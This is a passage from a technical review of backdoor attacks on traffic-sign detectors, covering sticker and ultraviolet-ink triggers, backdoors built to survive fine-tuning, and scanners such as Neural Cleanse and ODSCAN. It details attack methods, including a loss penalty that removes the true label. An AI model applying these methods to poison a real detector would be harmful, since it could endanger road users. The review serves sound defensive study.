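Even when the attack success rate is high, the detector may also draw a second, correctly labelled box around the same sign. In the *BadDet+* rerun of the label-changing attack, Faster R-CNN still drew a correctly labelled box around 44.7% of the objects. Dunnett and colleagues therefore report how often the detector still finds a triggered sign under its true label. After the best older defence, the median for this rate was 42.7%.

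Their own method worked far better. For each clean photograph, they compute a small change to one sign that makes the detector misread or miss it, then train the detector to label the altered sign correctly. Because a backdoored network already has an easy way to reach a wrong answer, the computed changes tend to exploit the backdoor, and training against them weakens it. Median attack success fell to 3.7%, and the detectors found and correctly identified 86.1% of triggered signs. With a quarter of the photographs, attack success was only 10.8%. The method also lowered the detectors' mAP on clean photographs by up to a tenth.

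So a user who suspects that a sign detector has a backdoor can now remove most of the backdoor with very little data. Someone who fine-tunes only to improve the detector wouldn't normally take this extra step.

### Backdoors designed to outlast full fine-tuning

Developers still vary in how much of a network they retrain. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) describes a popular method in which the developer mostly freezes the pretrained part or adjusts it slightly. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) reports that retraining the whole network remains common for vision networks of moderate size, and presents an attack designed for that case.

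The attacker starts with a clean pretrained network and some data similar to the user's. They fine-tune ten copies of the network on this data, to imitate what the user might do, and compute a faint trigger pattern that makes all ten give the target label. They then train the original network on the user's likely task and the backdoor together. Finally, they suppress the response to the trigger so that the published network behaves normally, and rely on the user's clean training to restore the backdoor.

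In one test, the user fine-tuned every layer of a network pretrained on everyday photographs, using clean images, to classify aerial and satellite scenes. The trigger still produced the attacker's target label, "parking lot", 87% of the time. With Yao and colleagues' latent backdoor, the rate was 2.3% in the same test, which agrees with their own result on faces.

Jin and colleagues found that a backdoor lasted longer when the network learned it alongside the ordinary task. This seems to conflict with *Fine-Pruning*, where a backdoor that shared neurons with the ordinary task became easier to remove by fine-tuning. Learning the two together was not enough, though, because fine-tuning largely erased the backdoor when Jin and colleagues replaced the computed trigger with random noise or a wave pattern. The computed trigger already worked on ten clean fine-tuned copies before the attacker poisoned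 anything, so some of its success may come from the pattern itself, as with the computed stickers that fool networks with no backdoor.

Fine-pruning worked poorly against this attack. Pruning before the user's training left the attack with a 60% success rate. Pruning afterwards reduced that to 20%, but clean accuracy fell from about 93% to 62%. When the user trained further to recover the accuracy, the attack's success rate rose again to 48%. Liu and colleagues had been unable to rule out a similar result.

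A change in the visual style of the user's images can defeat the attack. Jin and colleagues prepared a backdoor for photographs of house numbers, where the trigger made the network classify 45% of the other digits as the target. When the user instead fine-tuned the network on handwritten digits, the figure was 0.04%, although the ten classes were the same. Unlike a small bright sticker, the trigger is a faint change to the whole picture, altering each pixel by at most 3% of the brightness range. The networks were also all classifiers rather than detectors.

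An attacker can also find the modules of a network that typical fine-tuning barely changes and place the backdoor only there. These modules work much like frozen layers. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) describes such an attack on robot-control models that take in images and instructions and output movements. In tests on real robots, the attack still succeeded 79.8% of the time after clean fine-tuning, compared with 36.6% for an earlier attack.

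Instead of reusing the teacher's weights, some developers train a new student network to imitate its outputs on clean images, a method called knowledge distillation. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) reports that ordinary artificial triggers worked almost perfectly in the teacher but almost never in the student. The neurons that responded to these triggers barely activated on clean images, so the student had nothing to copy. A backdoor built on features common in clean images did carry over, but it failed when the student's training images left out the target class.

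The effect of the 2017 yellow square would probably fade if the whole network were retrained on another country's signs, as it did in the classifier fine-tuned from German to Belgian signs. An attacker using the 2026 methods could probably make a backdoor that survives better, especially if the old and new signs look alike. Nobody appears to have tried this on a traffic-sign detector with a sticker as the trigger.

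## Does a real sticker work on a real sign seen from a moving car?

A real sticker can trigger a backdoor that a detector learned from stickers pasted into images, but how often varies a lot with the type of detector and how the attacker made the poisoned images. Gu and colleagues' only evidence was one photograph of a real Post-it. Since 2024, researchers have also had video of stickered signs filmed from a moving car.

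### What a camera does to a sticker

When software pastes a sticker into a picture, every pixel of it comes out as intended. A real sticker has to pass through a camera, and much of it gets lost if the sign is far away. An object $W$ metres wide at a distance of $Z$ metres appears

$$w = \frac{fW}{Z}$$

pixels wide, where $f$ depends on the lens and the sensor. In the Swedish dashboard footage, a 90 cm sign was about 50 pixels wide from 30 metres, so $f$ was about 1,670. With that camera, a 30-inch stop sign 21 metres away is 60 pixels wide, and a 3-inch note on it is 6 pixels wide. From 64 metres, the sign is 20 pixels wide and the note only 2. A car travelling at 50 km/h takes about three seconds to get from 64 metres to 21.

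The note covers 1% of the sign's box at both distances, but at the farther one it spans only 4 pixels instead of 36, which is barely enough to show a yellow square. Software that pastes a two-pixel square produces four pure yellow pixels, whereas a real note of that size seldom lines up with the pixel grid. If it is half a pixel off in both directions, one pixel is fully yellow and the eight around it mix yellow with whatever is behind the note. Most video formats also store colour at half the resolution of brightness, which leaves roughly one colour reading for the whole note.

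Closer up, the car's movement becomes the bigger problem. Suppose the sign stands $X = 3$ metres to one side of the car's path and the shutter stays open for a hundredth of a second. At 50 km/h the car moves $\Delta Z = 0.14$ metres in that time, and the sign's image slides across the sensor by about

$$\frac{fX\,\Delta Z}{Z^2}$$

pixels. That is 1.7 pixels at 20 metres, a quarter of the note's width, and 7 pixels at 10 metres, more than half of it. In bright sun the shutter may be open for a tenth as long, and then the blur hardly matters. At dusk it does, and vibration adds to it.

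A yellow note also looks a different yellow in shade than in sun, and the camera's automatic colour correction shifts the colour again. The difference may be greater at night, because road signs reflect headlights back towards the driver and paper doesn't. A yellow note could then look like a dark patch on a bright sign. The bomb and flower stickers from 2017 would have to be printed, which would change their colours further.

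All this should affect a detector more than a classifier. Someone who uses a classifier normally crops the sign and resizes the crop to a fixed size, so a distant sticker is blurrier but still covers about the same share of the input. A detector has to recognize the sign at whatever size it appears in the scene. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a 2025 survey, reports that physical triggers such as Post-it notes were highly effective under many conditions in earlier tests, but sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality.

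### Filming stickered signs from the road

Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) make the main criticism of pasted stickers in *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors in the Physical World*. They put backdoors into several types of detector and tested them on recognising road signs from a car and vehicles from a drone. They concluded that the usual digital poisoning, in which software pastes the trigger into the training images, does not produce effective attacks on detectors in the real world, although it works on classifiers. This criticism applies to Gu and colleagues' method because they made their poisoned images by pasting.

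The evidence is a set of 44 videos, with more than 32,000 frames, that Doan and colleagues released. They filmed road signs with a phone on the dashboard of a car moving at 30 to 80 km/h, recording frames 3,840 pixels wide from 10 to 60 metres away. Some signs stood in direct sun and others in the shade of trees. They filmed vehicles from a drone flying at about 20 km/h, about 20 metres above the traffic.

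The four triggers were a blue Post-it note and a flower sticker on the signs, and two stickers called "target" and "RGB" on the roofs of cars. Doan and colleagues tried the Post-it near the top of the sign, near the bottom, in several places at once and just outside the sign. They also filmed without any trigger, and this footage can be used to check how a backdoored detector handles plain signs.

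The phone recorded far more detail than the cameras used for the 2017 training data. If it had a typical phone lens with a 65-degree view, a 3-inch note would be about 23 pixels wide from 10 metres and about 4 from 60. But detectors often shrink large frames before processing them. If a frame were shrunk to a third of its original width, the note would be little more than one pixel wide from 60 metres.

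Doan and colleagues then developed their own method, MORPHING, which they describe as cheap and remarkably successful with real triggers. *BadDet+* says the method uses photographs of real triggers and adds objects carrying them to empty parts of the training scenes. The detector therefore learns from stickers as a camera records them. Doan and colleagues report that real stickers worked even when the poisoned images had correct labels, or when the trigger in them was invisible.

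In demonstration videos from Doan and colleagues, detectors label real stop signs as 110 km/h signs when the trigger is present. They also mislabel give-way, T-junction, 80 km/h and several direction signs this way. The 2017 detector had a single class for all speed limits, whereas these detectors output a specific and dangerously high speed. In a second group of videos, the detectors fail to detect stop signs and five other kinds of sign.

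The videos prove that a sticker can work on a sign seen from a moving car, but they are showcase examples, so we can't use them to estimate how often it works.

### The size of the trigger in training

Digital poisoning probably failed partly because the trigger never changed size. In *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World*, Qian, Ji and colleagues (2023) trained YOLOv5 detectors to miss any person with a picture of a face on them, using about 118,000 everyday photographs and poisoning 10% of the people in them. When they pasted the face at a single fixed size, between 20 and 120 pixels across, the attack worked on 31% to 50% of people. When they scaled the face to the person, it worked on 86%.

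*BadDet+* separates the effect of trigger size more cleanly. It reran an earlier attack that makes objects disappear from Faster R-CNN's output, training it with triggers of one size. The attack succeeded 61.8% of the time on test triggers of that size, but only 38.2% of the time when the trigger scaled with the object. Training with triggers of random sizes raised the success rate on scaled triggers to 61.9% and left the rate on fixed-size triggers almost unchanged.

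Gu and colleagues had already scaled their stickers to the sign in the 2017 attack, but they didn't vary light, blur or angle. Qian and colleagues found that those matter too, even for a backdoor trained on scaled triggers. Strong motion blur cut that backdoor's success rate from 79% to 10%. Reducing colour saturation by a fifth cut it to 55%, and reducing it by four-fifths cut it to 25%.

They tried to fix this with more training. They computed changes to the trigger that made the detector find the person again, then trained the detector to miss the person anyway. This helped against moderate disturbance but not against the most severe. The success rate was 81% under fairly heavy blur, but 15% under the strongest blur and 45% with the colours at their weakest.

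They also tested distance and angle in computer-generated scenes where figures wore a T-shirt with the face on it. The table gives the percentage of figures that each detector missed.

| Backdoored detector | 2 m | 7 m | 12 m | Facing camera | Turned 30° | Turned 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra training | 91.7 | 16.7 | 12.5 | 91.7 | 20.8 | 4.2 |
| With the extra training | 100 | 83.3 | 79.2 | 100 | 75.0 | 29.2 |

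All the percentages are multiples of one twenty-fourth, so each probably comes from only 24 pictures, but the drop in the first row is too big to be chance. A backdoor that works nine times in ten from close up may hardly work from seven metres, or when the trigger is turned 30 degrees away.

Qian and colleagues printed the T-shirt and filmed nine phone videos, indoors and on a roof, in sun and rain. The detector with the extra training missed the wearer in 36% to 78% of cases, or 60% on average. The average miss rate was 8% for the comparison backdoor and 2% for a detector without a backdoor. A stickered sign has the advantage of being flat and rigid, whereas a shirt folds. But a shirt print is much bigger than a Post-it, and the videos weren't filmed from a moving car.

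### A second test on the same road signs

In *BadDet+* (January 2026), Dunnett and colleagues reran the older attacks on the sign videos from Doan and colleagues. They criticized earlier researchers for counting an attack as a success whenever the false label appeared, even if the detector also drew a box with the true one. They also objected that some had used mAP to show that objects disappeared, although duplicate or badly placed boxes lower mAP as well, and that most had tested only one size or one position of trigger. Their last complaint was that MORPHING needs a separate collection of pictures and enough empty space in the scene.

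Their own attack changes the training itself as well as the data. For every predicted box that overlaps a stickered sign, they add a penalty to the loss:

$$-\log\big[1 - \sigma(z - \tau)\big]$$

Here $z$ is the detector's raw score for the sign's true label, $\tau$ is a threshold, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the score is 3 above the threshold, the penalty is about 3. If it is 3 below, the penalty is about 0.05. Training therefore lowers the true label's score on stickered signs and has almost no effect once that score is well below $\tau$.

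Dunnett and colleagues trained four types of detector on Mapillary street photographs with labelled signs. They pasted in a blue square a tenth as wide as the sign, about the proportions of a Post-it on a stop sign. They left out squares narrower than 4 pixels, so the training data had no stickered signs less than 40 pixels wide. With the Swedish camera, a 30-inch sign is 40 pixels wide at 32 metres.

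The table shows the results, in percent, for the label-changing attack, averaged over three positions of the note. "Plain poisoning" is the *BadDet* method of pasting a trigger and changing the label, which is close to what Gu and colleagues did. The last column, calculated from the two before it, gives the largest possible share of signs that had the false label and no longer had the true one.

| Detector and attack | Pasted squares: false label | Real notes: false label | Real notes: true label still there | Real notes: false label only, at most |
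|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, plain poisoning | 95.7 | 94.1 | 99.0 | 1.0 |
| Faster R-CNN, MORPHING | 70.6 | 75.7 | 84.0 | 16.0 |
| Faster R-CNN, *BadDet+* | 97.8 | 89.8 | 26.8 | 73.2 |
| FCOS, plain poisoning | 93.3 | 79.8 | 81.2 | 18.8 |
| FCOS, MORPHING | 60.0 | 76.7 | 82.7 | 17.3 |
| FCOS, *BadDet+* | 96.4 | 85.2 | 44.4 | 55.6 |
| DINO, plain poisoning | 94.1 | 79.8 | 22.2 | 77.8 |
| DINO, MORPHING | 22.3 | 42.1 | 34.3 | 42.1 |
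| DINO, *BadDet+* | 95.7 | 81.5 | 18.5 | 81.5 |
| YOLOv5, plain poisoning | 96.6 | 82.1 | 21.8 | 78.2 |
| YOLOv5, MORPHING | 66.4 | 73.7 | 30.1 | 69.9 |
| YOLOv5, *BadDet+* | 92.0 | 67.7 | 30.9 | 67.7 |

The second column of figures seems at first to contradict Doan and colleagues. Plain poisoning produced the false label on 80% to 94% of signs with a real note, and it beat MORPHING on every detector.

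The next column resolves most of the contradiction for Faster R-CNN and FCOS. Faster R-CNN with plain poisoning still gave the true label to 99% of the stickered signs, so the false label replaced the true one on at most 1% of them. A car's software would receive both labels for nearly every sign. Whether the attack is effective then depends on how the software handles two conflicting boxes, which an attacker could hardly rely on.

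The Faster R-CNN figure may not measure the sticker's effect, because this detector may often have drawn the false label on signs with no sticker. That would explain why plain poisoning lowered its mAP on clean images from 55.3 to 48.7, a much larger drop than for the other three detectors. It would also explain why, when the training squares were in random positions, the false label appeared on 97.8% of real notes but only 94.0% of pasted squares, which is otherwise odd. The videos without triggers could show whether the detector mislabeled signs with no sticker, but *BadDet+* reports no such check.

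The results for DINO and YOLOv5 are harder to reconcile with Doan and colleagues' conclusion. Plain poisoning made these detectors replace the true label with the false one on at least 58% and 60% of stickered signs, respectively. These minimums are the differences between the two rates for real notes. By most standards this is an effective attack, and it required only pasted squares and false labels.

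The two studies' results may differ because they set up the attack differently. Dunnett and colleagues trained their detectors on broad groups of signs and scaled the square to each sign. Doan and colleagues' detectors had the harder task of identifying individual signs, such as 110 km/h. Methods also often do worse when a rival group reruns them, and MORPHING did much worse here than its inventors' description suggests.

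The comparison between pasted and real triggers still supports the idea behind MORPHING. With plain poisoning, all four detectors responded 2 to 15 points less to real notes than to pasted squares, whereas with MORPHING they all responded 5 to 20 points more. The two sets of test images differ in other ways, and the videos may be easier, but in that case plain poisoning should have gained from them too. Training with photographs of real triggers seems to close the gap, although in this rerun MORPHING started from such a low level that it rarely outperformed plain poisoning.

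Dunnett and colleagues attribute the differences between detectors to how they are trained. In Faster R-CNN and FCOS, several predicted boxes can count as correct for the same object during training, so changing the label of a stickered sign spreads the correction over all of them, and some keep the true label. Dunnett and colleagues say DINO and YOLOv5 assign one prediction to each object, which concentrates the correction. The results in the table fit this explanation, and so does a further test in which they raised the share of poisoned images. A higher share reduced the double labels on DINO and YOLOv5, but Faster R-CNN and FCOS still produced some when every eligible image carried a sticker.

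The penalty solved much of this problem on Faster R-CNN, where the false label replaced the true one on at least 63% of the real stickered signs. On YOLOv5, the penalty worked worse than the plain method. With the best attack for each detector, a real note probably works on between half and four-fifths of the signs in these videos.

### Signs that disappear

A detector that misses a stop sign could be as dangerous as one that mislabels it, but causing a miss with a real sticker has proved harder. *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection* (2022) describes training detectors to miss any object with the trigger on it, and reports that this worked in both digital and physical tests. When Dunnett and colleagues ran that attack on the sign videos, it hid 38% of stickered signs from YOLOv5, 27% from DINO, 15% from FCOS and 0.5% from Faster R-CNN.

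MORPHING did better on three of the four, hiding between 8% and 55% of signs. The penalty method hid between 60% and 85%. The tiny figure for Faster R-CNN is a rough control, since it implies that this type of detector rarely misses these signs on its own. The backdoor must therefore have caused nearly all of the misses when the penalty method hid 62% of the signs from Faster R-CNN.

In *BadDet+*, Dunnett and colleagues attribute the difficulty of making a detector miss an object to the huge number of times it correctly predicts "nothing here" in every image. A few more "nothing here" examples have little influence on training. A false label such as "speed limit" is much rarer and has more effect. In this respect, Gu and colleagues picked the easier goal by changing the label.

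### Ink that shows only under ultraviolet light

Anyone can see and remove a sticky note on a stop sign. Two recent studies therefore used fluorescent ink, which is transparent until someone shines an ultraviolet lamp on it. Both tested real painted signs, but neither filmed them from a moving car.

In *FIGhost*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) put backdoors into two detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv11, and into two models that answer written questions about a picture. The trigger was a red heart in glowing ink. They made the poisoned images using photographs of the ink in different light and from different distances, with software to interpolate between them. They then photographed a real 60 cm sign 104 times, with the camera and the lamp both five metres away.

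The attack worked in at least 98 of the 104 photographs (94.23%) for every model and each of three goals: hiding a sign, making a blank sign look like a stop sign, and changing a sign's label. For the last goal, the two detectors gave the false label "stop" in 96% to 100% of cases. This might make a car brake for no reason, the reverse of the 2017 attack. The method doesn't seem to depend on that choice of label, though Yuan and colleagues didn't test the opposite direction.

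Five metres is very close. The heart is about a sixth as wide as a square sign, compared with a tenth for the Post-it, so it was about 10 cm wide on this sign. In the Swedish dashboard camera's picture, it would be 33 pixels wide from five metres and 8 pixels wide from 20. Yuan and colleagues found that the attack's success dropped sharply beyond 20 metres, because the sign becomes too small in the picture. They argue this matters little, since a car acts on a sign only once it is near enough to recognise it. That may be true for a car moving slowly through a car park, but at ordinary speeds 20 metres leaves very little time to act.

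The light was favourable too, because the glow stands out less when more light falls on the sign. Yuan and colleagues ran the main test at 1,000 lux, and open daylight is usually at least ten times brighter.

In the second study, *FRBAT* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues fixed a sign to a tripod on a closed road and lit the ink with a lamp of the same maximum power, 120 watts. They tested a classifier from one to four metres away, at angles of up to 25 degrees either side. By day the attack worked in 90% to 100% of trials from one and two metres. From three metres onwards the pattern was no longer clearly visible, and they give no result. At night the attack still worked in most trials from four metres, although success fell to 50% at one of the angles.

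Success rates of 94% and above in these studies don't contradict the lower figures from the road, because they were measured with a large trigger, close to the camera and in controlled light. The 2026 attack was more practical in one way, since Wu and colleagues assumed an attacker who could only add poisoned images to a dataset. But they attacked a classifier, and data poisoning had already worked on that kind of network.

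Viewpoint is a bigger problem for triggers that are not flat, because they look different from every side. *DETOUR* uses a real mug and trains the detector on pictures of it from many views, so that it responds to the mug from any of them. Here again, the poisoned training images show the real object as a camera sees it.

### How far the 2017 claim holds on the road

A detector that has seen only pasted squares in training can respond to real sticky notes filmed from a car, in sun and shade. The results for DINO and YOLOv5 show this much more firmly than Gu and colleagues' single photograph of a Post-it could. The colour shouldn't matter much. Dunnett and colleagues used blue squares to match the notes in the videos, but the attack worked slightly better when they tried yellow squares on pasted test images.

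The 2017 success rate of more than 90% was measured on pasted squares and does not hold for real notes. In the 2026 tests, plain poisoning scored above 90% on pasted squares with all four detectors, but the rate fell to about 80% on real notes for three of them. Those notes were on signs filmed from at most 60 metres away with a high-resolution camera. A cheaper camera, dusk or a sharp angle would presumably lower the rate further, but nobody has measured by how much for a sticker on a sign.

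The greatest doubt is whether the sticker removed the true label. Gu and colleagues used Faster R-CNN, and in the 2026 tests plain poisoning of that detector almost never did so. If their detector behaved the same way, it would have reported both a speed-limit sign and a stop sign in the same place. Their random-target results suggest otherwise, because accuracy on stickered signs fell to 1.3%, which is hard to explain if the correct boxes survived. But this depends on how they scored a sign with two boxes, which they don't say. They may have poisoned a larger share of the images than the 2026 tests did, or their older version of the detector may have learned differently.

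An attacker who controls the whole training job, as in the first scenario of Gu and colleagues, can add a penalty against the true label and make the attack work on real notes with Faster R-CNN too. If the attacker can only slip pasted images into a public dataset, the result depends on which detector the victim chooses. The attack would probably work on most signs with DINO or YOLOv5, provided the attacker could poison enough images, but with Faster R-CNN it would mostly add a second, contradictory label.

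None of these studies reports results for a car's whole approach to a sign. Like the 2017 figures, their results count separate images, so they don't show when during an approach the false label appears. If the backdoor fails mostly in the far frames, where the note is only a few pixels wide, the detector would first report a stop sign and then change to the false label as the car came closer.

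## Can the backdoor be found by inspecting or monitoring the network?

Existing tools would probably find the yellow-square backdoor that turns stop signs into speed-limit signs, but would probably struggle with the random-target version. Both judgements rest on tests of other networks, because nobody appears to have run the tools on the 2017 detectors. Some of the tools examine a network before anyone uses it, and others check each camera picture while the network is running. (A signature or hash only shows that a downloaded file is the one its publisher released, so it can't reveal a backdoor that the publisher put there.)

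### The smallest patch for each label

The defence in *Neural Cleanse* looks for a backdoor by computing, for each label, the smallest patch that makes the network classify every sign as that label. Making a network classify every sign as "speed limit" normally takes a large patch, because the patch has to outweigh everything else in the picture. If the network has a backdoor that targets that label, a patch the size of the trigger is enough. A suspiciously small patch for one label therefore suggests a backdoor.

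For a label $y_t$, the defender computes a colour pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, whose value at each pixel runs from 0 (keep the original) to 1 (replace it). Pasting the patch into a picture $x$ gives

$$A(x,m,\Delta) = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta$$

and the search solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_{x} \ell\big(y_t, f(A(x,m,\Delta))\big) + \lambda |m|$$

The loss $\ell$ is low when the network $f$ labels the patched pictures $y_t$, and $|m|$, the sum of the mask's values, measures the size of the patch. The program adjusts $\lambda$ as it runs so that the final patch works on more than 99% of the pictures. The defender needs the network's weights and some correctly labelled clean pictures, but doesn't need to know anything about the trigger.

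After repeating the search for every label, the defender compares the patch sizes $s_i$ using an anomaly index:

$$\frac{|s_t - \text{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \cdot \text{median}\,|s_i - \text{median}(s)|}$$

A patch counts as a sign of a backdoor if it is smaller than the median and has an index above 2. Suppose five labels have patches of 15, 90, 100, 105 and 120 pixels. The median is 100, and the median distance from it is 10. The 15-pixel patch is 85 pixels below the median, so its index is 85 / (1.4826 × 10), or about 5.7, where 1.4826 is the standard scaling factor for the median distance.

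In the test on German signs, which reproduced the BadNets attack with a white square in the corner of the picture, the backdoored classifier's index was above 3 and the clean one's was below 2. The search also recovered the trigger quite accurately, finding a 14.7-pixel patch in the same corner as the real 16-pixel one. The same rule separated backdoored from clean networks for digit and face recognition, with no false alarms on six clean networks. In one backdoored face network, however, it wrongly flagged 23 labels along with the backdoor's real target.

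A recovered patch can help repair the classifier. The defenders pasted it onto a fifth of a small set of clean sign pictures, kept the correct labels and trained the classifier on the set once. Attack success fell from 97.4% to 0.14%, while accuracy on plain signs fell from 96.5% to 92.9%. The same training without the patch left attack success at 95.7%.

The patch can also help monitor a network in use, because it activates nearly the same neurons as the real trigger. A filter that flagged pictures that strongly activated those neurons missed fewer than 2% of triggered pictures in the four networks poisoned by the BadNets method, at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

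### Three labels and one poisoned class

The 2017 detector has only three labels, which is too few for the anomaly index. Call the three patch sizes $a < b < c$. The median is $b$, and the median distance from it is the smaller of the two gaps, so the index of the smallest patch is

$$\frac{b-a}{1.4826 \cdot \min(b-a,\; c-b)}$$

Whether the test raises an alarm depends mostly on how close the two untargeted labels are in patch size. If the gap between the smallest and middle patches is less than the gap between the middle and largest, the index is 0.67, however small the smallest patch is. Otherwise, the index exceeds the alarm threshold of 2 only when the lower gap is at least about three times the upper one. Patches of 15, 100 and 140 pixels give an index of 1.4 and no alarm, while patches of 15, 100 and 110 pixels give 5.7.

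The rule would also flag some clean detectors, meaning those with no backdoor. For example, a clean detector with patches of 50, 100 and 110 pixels would have an index of 3.4 and be flagged. If a clean detector's three patch sizes were drawn uniformly at random from some range, the rule would flag it about one time in four. A defender could instead compare the sizes with those from clean detectors of the same signs, but a user who had a clean detector wouldn't need the suspect one.

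The search may also fail because Gu and colleagues put stickers only on stop signs for the targeted attack. It looks for a patch that makes the detector label every sign as a speed-limit sign, including the yellow warning signs. Gu and colleagues don't report how their targeted detectors labelled warning signs with stickers. If the detector learned that a yellow square means "speed limit" on any sign, the search would find the square. If it learned this only for squares on red octagons, the patch would have to grow until it changed the labels of warning signs too, and could end up as large as the one found in a network without a backdoor.

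*Neural Cleanse* suggests handling such cases by running a separate search for each pair of true and false labels. This would need 1,806 searches for the German signs but only six for the 2017 detector. Six patch sizes also make a better comparison than three. The only test of the idea, on one backdoor in a digit classifier, succeeded.

The random-target version is harder to find, because the sticker doesn't consistently produce one label. A plain yellow square would produce any given wrong label only about half the time, and the search requires 99%. A slightly different shade or position might push the detector towards one label, but then all three labels would probably have small patches, and none would stand out.

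Similarly, the anomaly index no longer flagged backdoors on the German signs when more than 8 of the 43 labels had their own. The search still recovered the right patches, and a person could see that they looked like triggers. Someone inspecting the 2017 detector by eye might also become suspicious if small yellow squares kept turning up.

### Test pictures that reveal a backdoor

*Universal Litmus Patterns* compares a suspect network with other networks instead of comparing its labels with each other. The defender first trains a large collection of classifiers, half of them with backdoors. The defender then computes a few artificial pictures to which clean and backdoored networks respond differently. With $f_n$ for the networks in the collection, $c_n$ for whether each has a backdoor, and $z_1$ to $z_M$ for the pictures, the training solves

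$$\arg\min_{z,h} \sum_{n} L\big(h(f_n(z_1),\dots,f_n(z_M)),\, c_n\big) + \lambda\sum_{m} R(z_m)$$

Here $h$ is a simple classifier that takes all of a network's outputs on the pictures and estimates the probability of a backdoor. The last term keeps the pictures smooth. To test a new network, the defender only has to run it on the pictures and pass the outputs to $h$, which doesn't require access to the network's weights.

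The collection contained 1,000 clean and 1,000 backdoored classifiers of German signs for each of two network designs. These backdoors resemble the 2017 stop-sign attack more closely than a white square in the corner does. Each one made the network misread one type of sign as one other type, and software pasted the sticker at a random place on the sign. The test networks had stickers and pairs of signs that hadn't appeared in training.

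The study reports the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random backdoored network gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. Ten pictures gave an AUC of 0.90 on one design and 0.96 on the other. A simplified version of Neural Cleanse, which searched every pair of labels and knew the trigger's size, scored 0.74 on the first design. It took about 30 minutes per network, compared with 20 milliseconds for the pictures. Even with an AUC of 0.90, a defender who wanted to catch nearly every backdoor might have to reject many clean networks.

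This method works when only one type of sign is poisoned and doesn't need many labels for comparison, so it avoids two of the obstacles in the 2017 case. But it has been tested only on classifiers, and not on a random-target backdoor. To use it on a detector, the defender would first have to train hundreds of detectors on American signs. An attacker who knew the pictures and had $h$ could also train a backdoored network that passed the test.

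### Scanning a whole detector

A patch search is much slower on a detector than on a classifier, because the patch could be almost anywhere in the scene and could affect any of thousands of boxes. *Django* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) presented an early patch search for detectors. *ODSCAN* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024) presented one fast enough for a contest that allowed ten minutes per detector, whereas several searches designed for classifiers took 50 hours on average.

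Their scanner first pastes random patches on or near the objects in a few clean pictures and records how strongly the detector then favours each wrong label. It keeps the five pairs of true and false labels where this effect is strongest, since poisoning should have brought those labels closer together. For each pair, it then computes a patch that pushes every box near the object towards the false label, before concentrating on the boxes that respond most. The scanner reports a backdoor if the patch works often enough and the detector's confidence in the false label is high enough.

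The defender needs the detector's weights and usually about 20 clean pictures per class. The tests included attacks that change an object's label, hide the object, shift its bounding box or create an object that isn't there. On 304 clean and 290 backdoored detectors from TrojAI, a contest run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, average accuracy was 94%, compared with 61% for methods adapted from classifiers. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) repeats both figures.

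Overall accuracy doesn't separate missed backdoors from false alarms. With roughly equal numbers of clean and backdoored detectors, 94% accuracy could mean that the scanner caught every backdoor but wrongly flagged about 12% of clean detectors, or that it raised no false alarms but missed about 12% of backdoored ones. In the harder of two contest rounds, the scanner came first with an AUC of 0.926, and the runner-up reached 0.763. Learning from a collection of known networks worked less well in that round than it had for German signs. The best entry that classified detectors by their weights had 185 detectors to learn from and reached an AUC of only 0.694.

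The scanner checks pairs of labels, so poisoning only stop signs would not hide the backdoor. It also tests a patch against fixed thresholds rather than comparing it with other labels, so it should work with three classes. However, the triggers were digital, and the overall scores don't show results for traffic signs separately.

### A scanner that failed on other detectors

The same scanner did much worse in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (August 2026). Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested it on 216 detectors with backdoors that affect every object in the scene at once, and it found none of them.

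Their own method counts labels. Wang and colleagues run the detector on a few hundred clean pictures and count how often each label appears before the detector discards its weak and duplicate boxes. They compare the shares $\hat{B}$ with each class's share $\hat{R}$ of the objects in the training set, and report a backdoor if

$$JS(\hat{B}\,\|\,\hat{R}) > \tau$$

where $JS$, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is zero for identical shares and grows as they move apart. The idea is that training on false labels makes a detector favour or avoid certain classes even when no trigger is present. The defender needs the early boxes, the clean pictures and the class counts, but not the weights.

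The table gives their results for a trigger that changes the label of every object in the picture. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of backdoored detectors found, and the second is the percentage of clean detectors wrongly flagged. The middle results column is for a method from *Towards Robust Object Detection* (Zhang, 2024) that checks for disagreement between the part of a detector that proposes boxes and the part that labels them. It works only on detectors with two such parts.

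| Detector and pictures | Label counts | Disagreement between parts | Detector patch search |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, VOC | 100 / 0 | not applicable | 0 / 0 |
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 83.3 / 0 | 88.9 / 16.7 | 0 / 0 |
| YOLOv5, COCO | 83.3 / 0 | not applicable | 0 / 0 |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 100 / 0 | 83.3 / 66.7 | 0 / 0 |

These figures overstate how well all three methods work, because Wang and colleagues chose each threshold to maximize accuracy on the same detectors they used for the evaluation. Each setting also had only 18 clean detectors, so a method that raised no false alarms could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as about 15%.

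The patch search might still find a stop-sign backdoor, because it looks for a patch that changes one kind of object into another, and the attacks in these tests don't do that. A further test is more worrying because it included the *BadDet* attack in which a trigger relabels only the object it is on. Averaged over that and other attacks, the patch search had an AUC of 0.58, barely better than guessing, while counting labels reached 0.87. Wang and colleagues say that the patch search tries only patches of one solid colour, which would explain why it can't recover a chessboard. This limit wouldn't stop it from recovering a yellow square, but it might stop it from recovering the bomb and flower stickers.

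Counting labels might also work on the targeted 2017 detector. If the American training set had the class shares that the 2017 averages imply, about 23% of its signs were speed-limit signs. That share would rise to 41% if the attacker copied every stop sign and labelled the copies "speed limit". A detector trained on the enlarged set might therefore predict "speed limit" more often among its lower-confidence predictions on plain signs. The random-target attack spreads its false labels over all three classes, so it should shift the counts less.

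But users normally rely on the trainer to tell them what was in the training set, and a malicious trainer could hide much of the shift by including the poisoned copies in the class counts. Wang and colleagues also tested only everyday objects, with 20 or 80 classes, and it isn't clear how well three class counts would separate clean from backdoored detectors.

### Checking each picture from the camera

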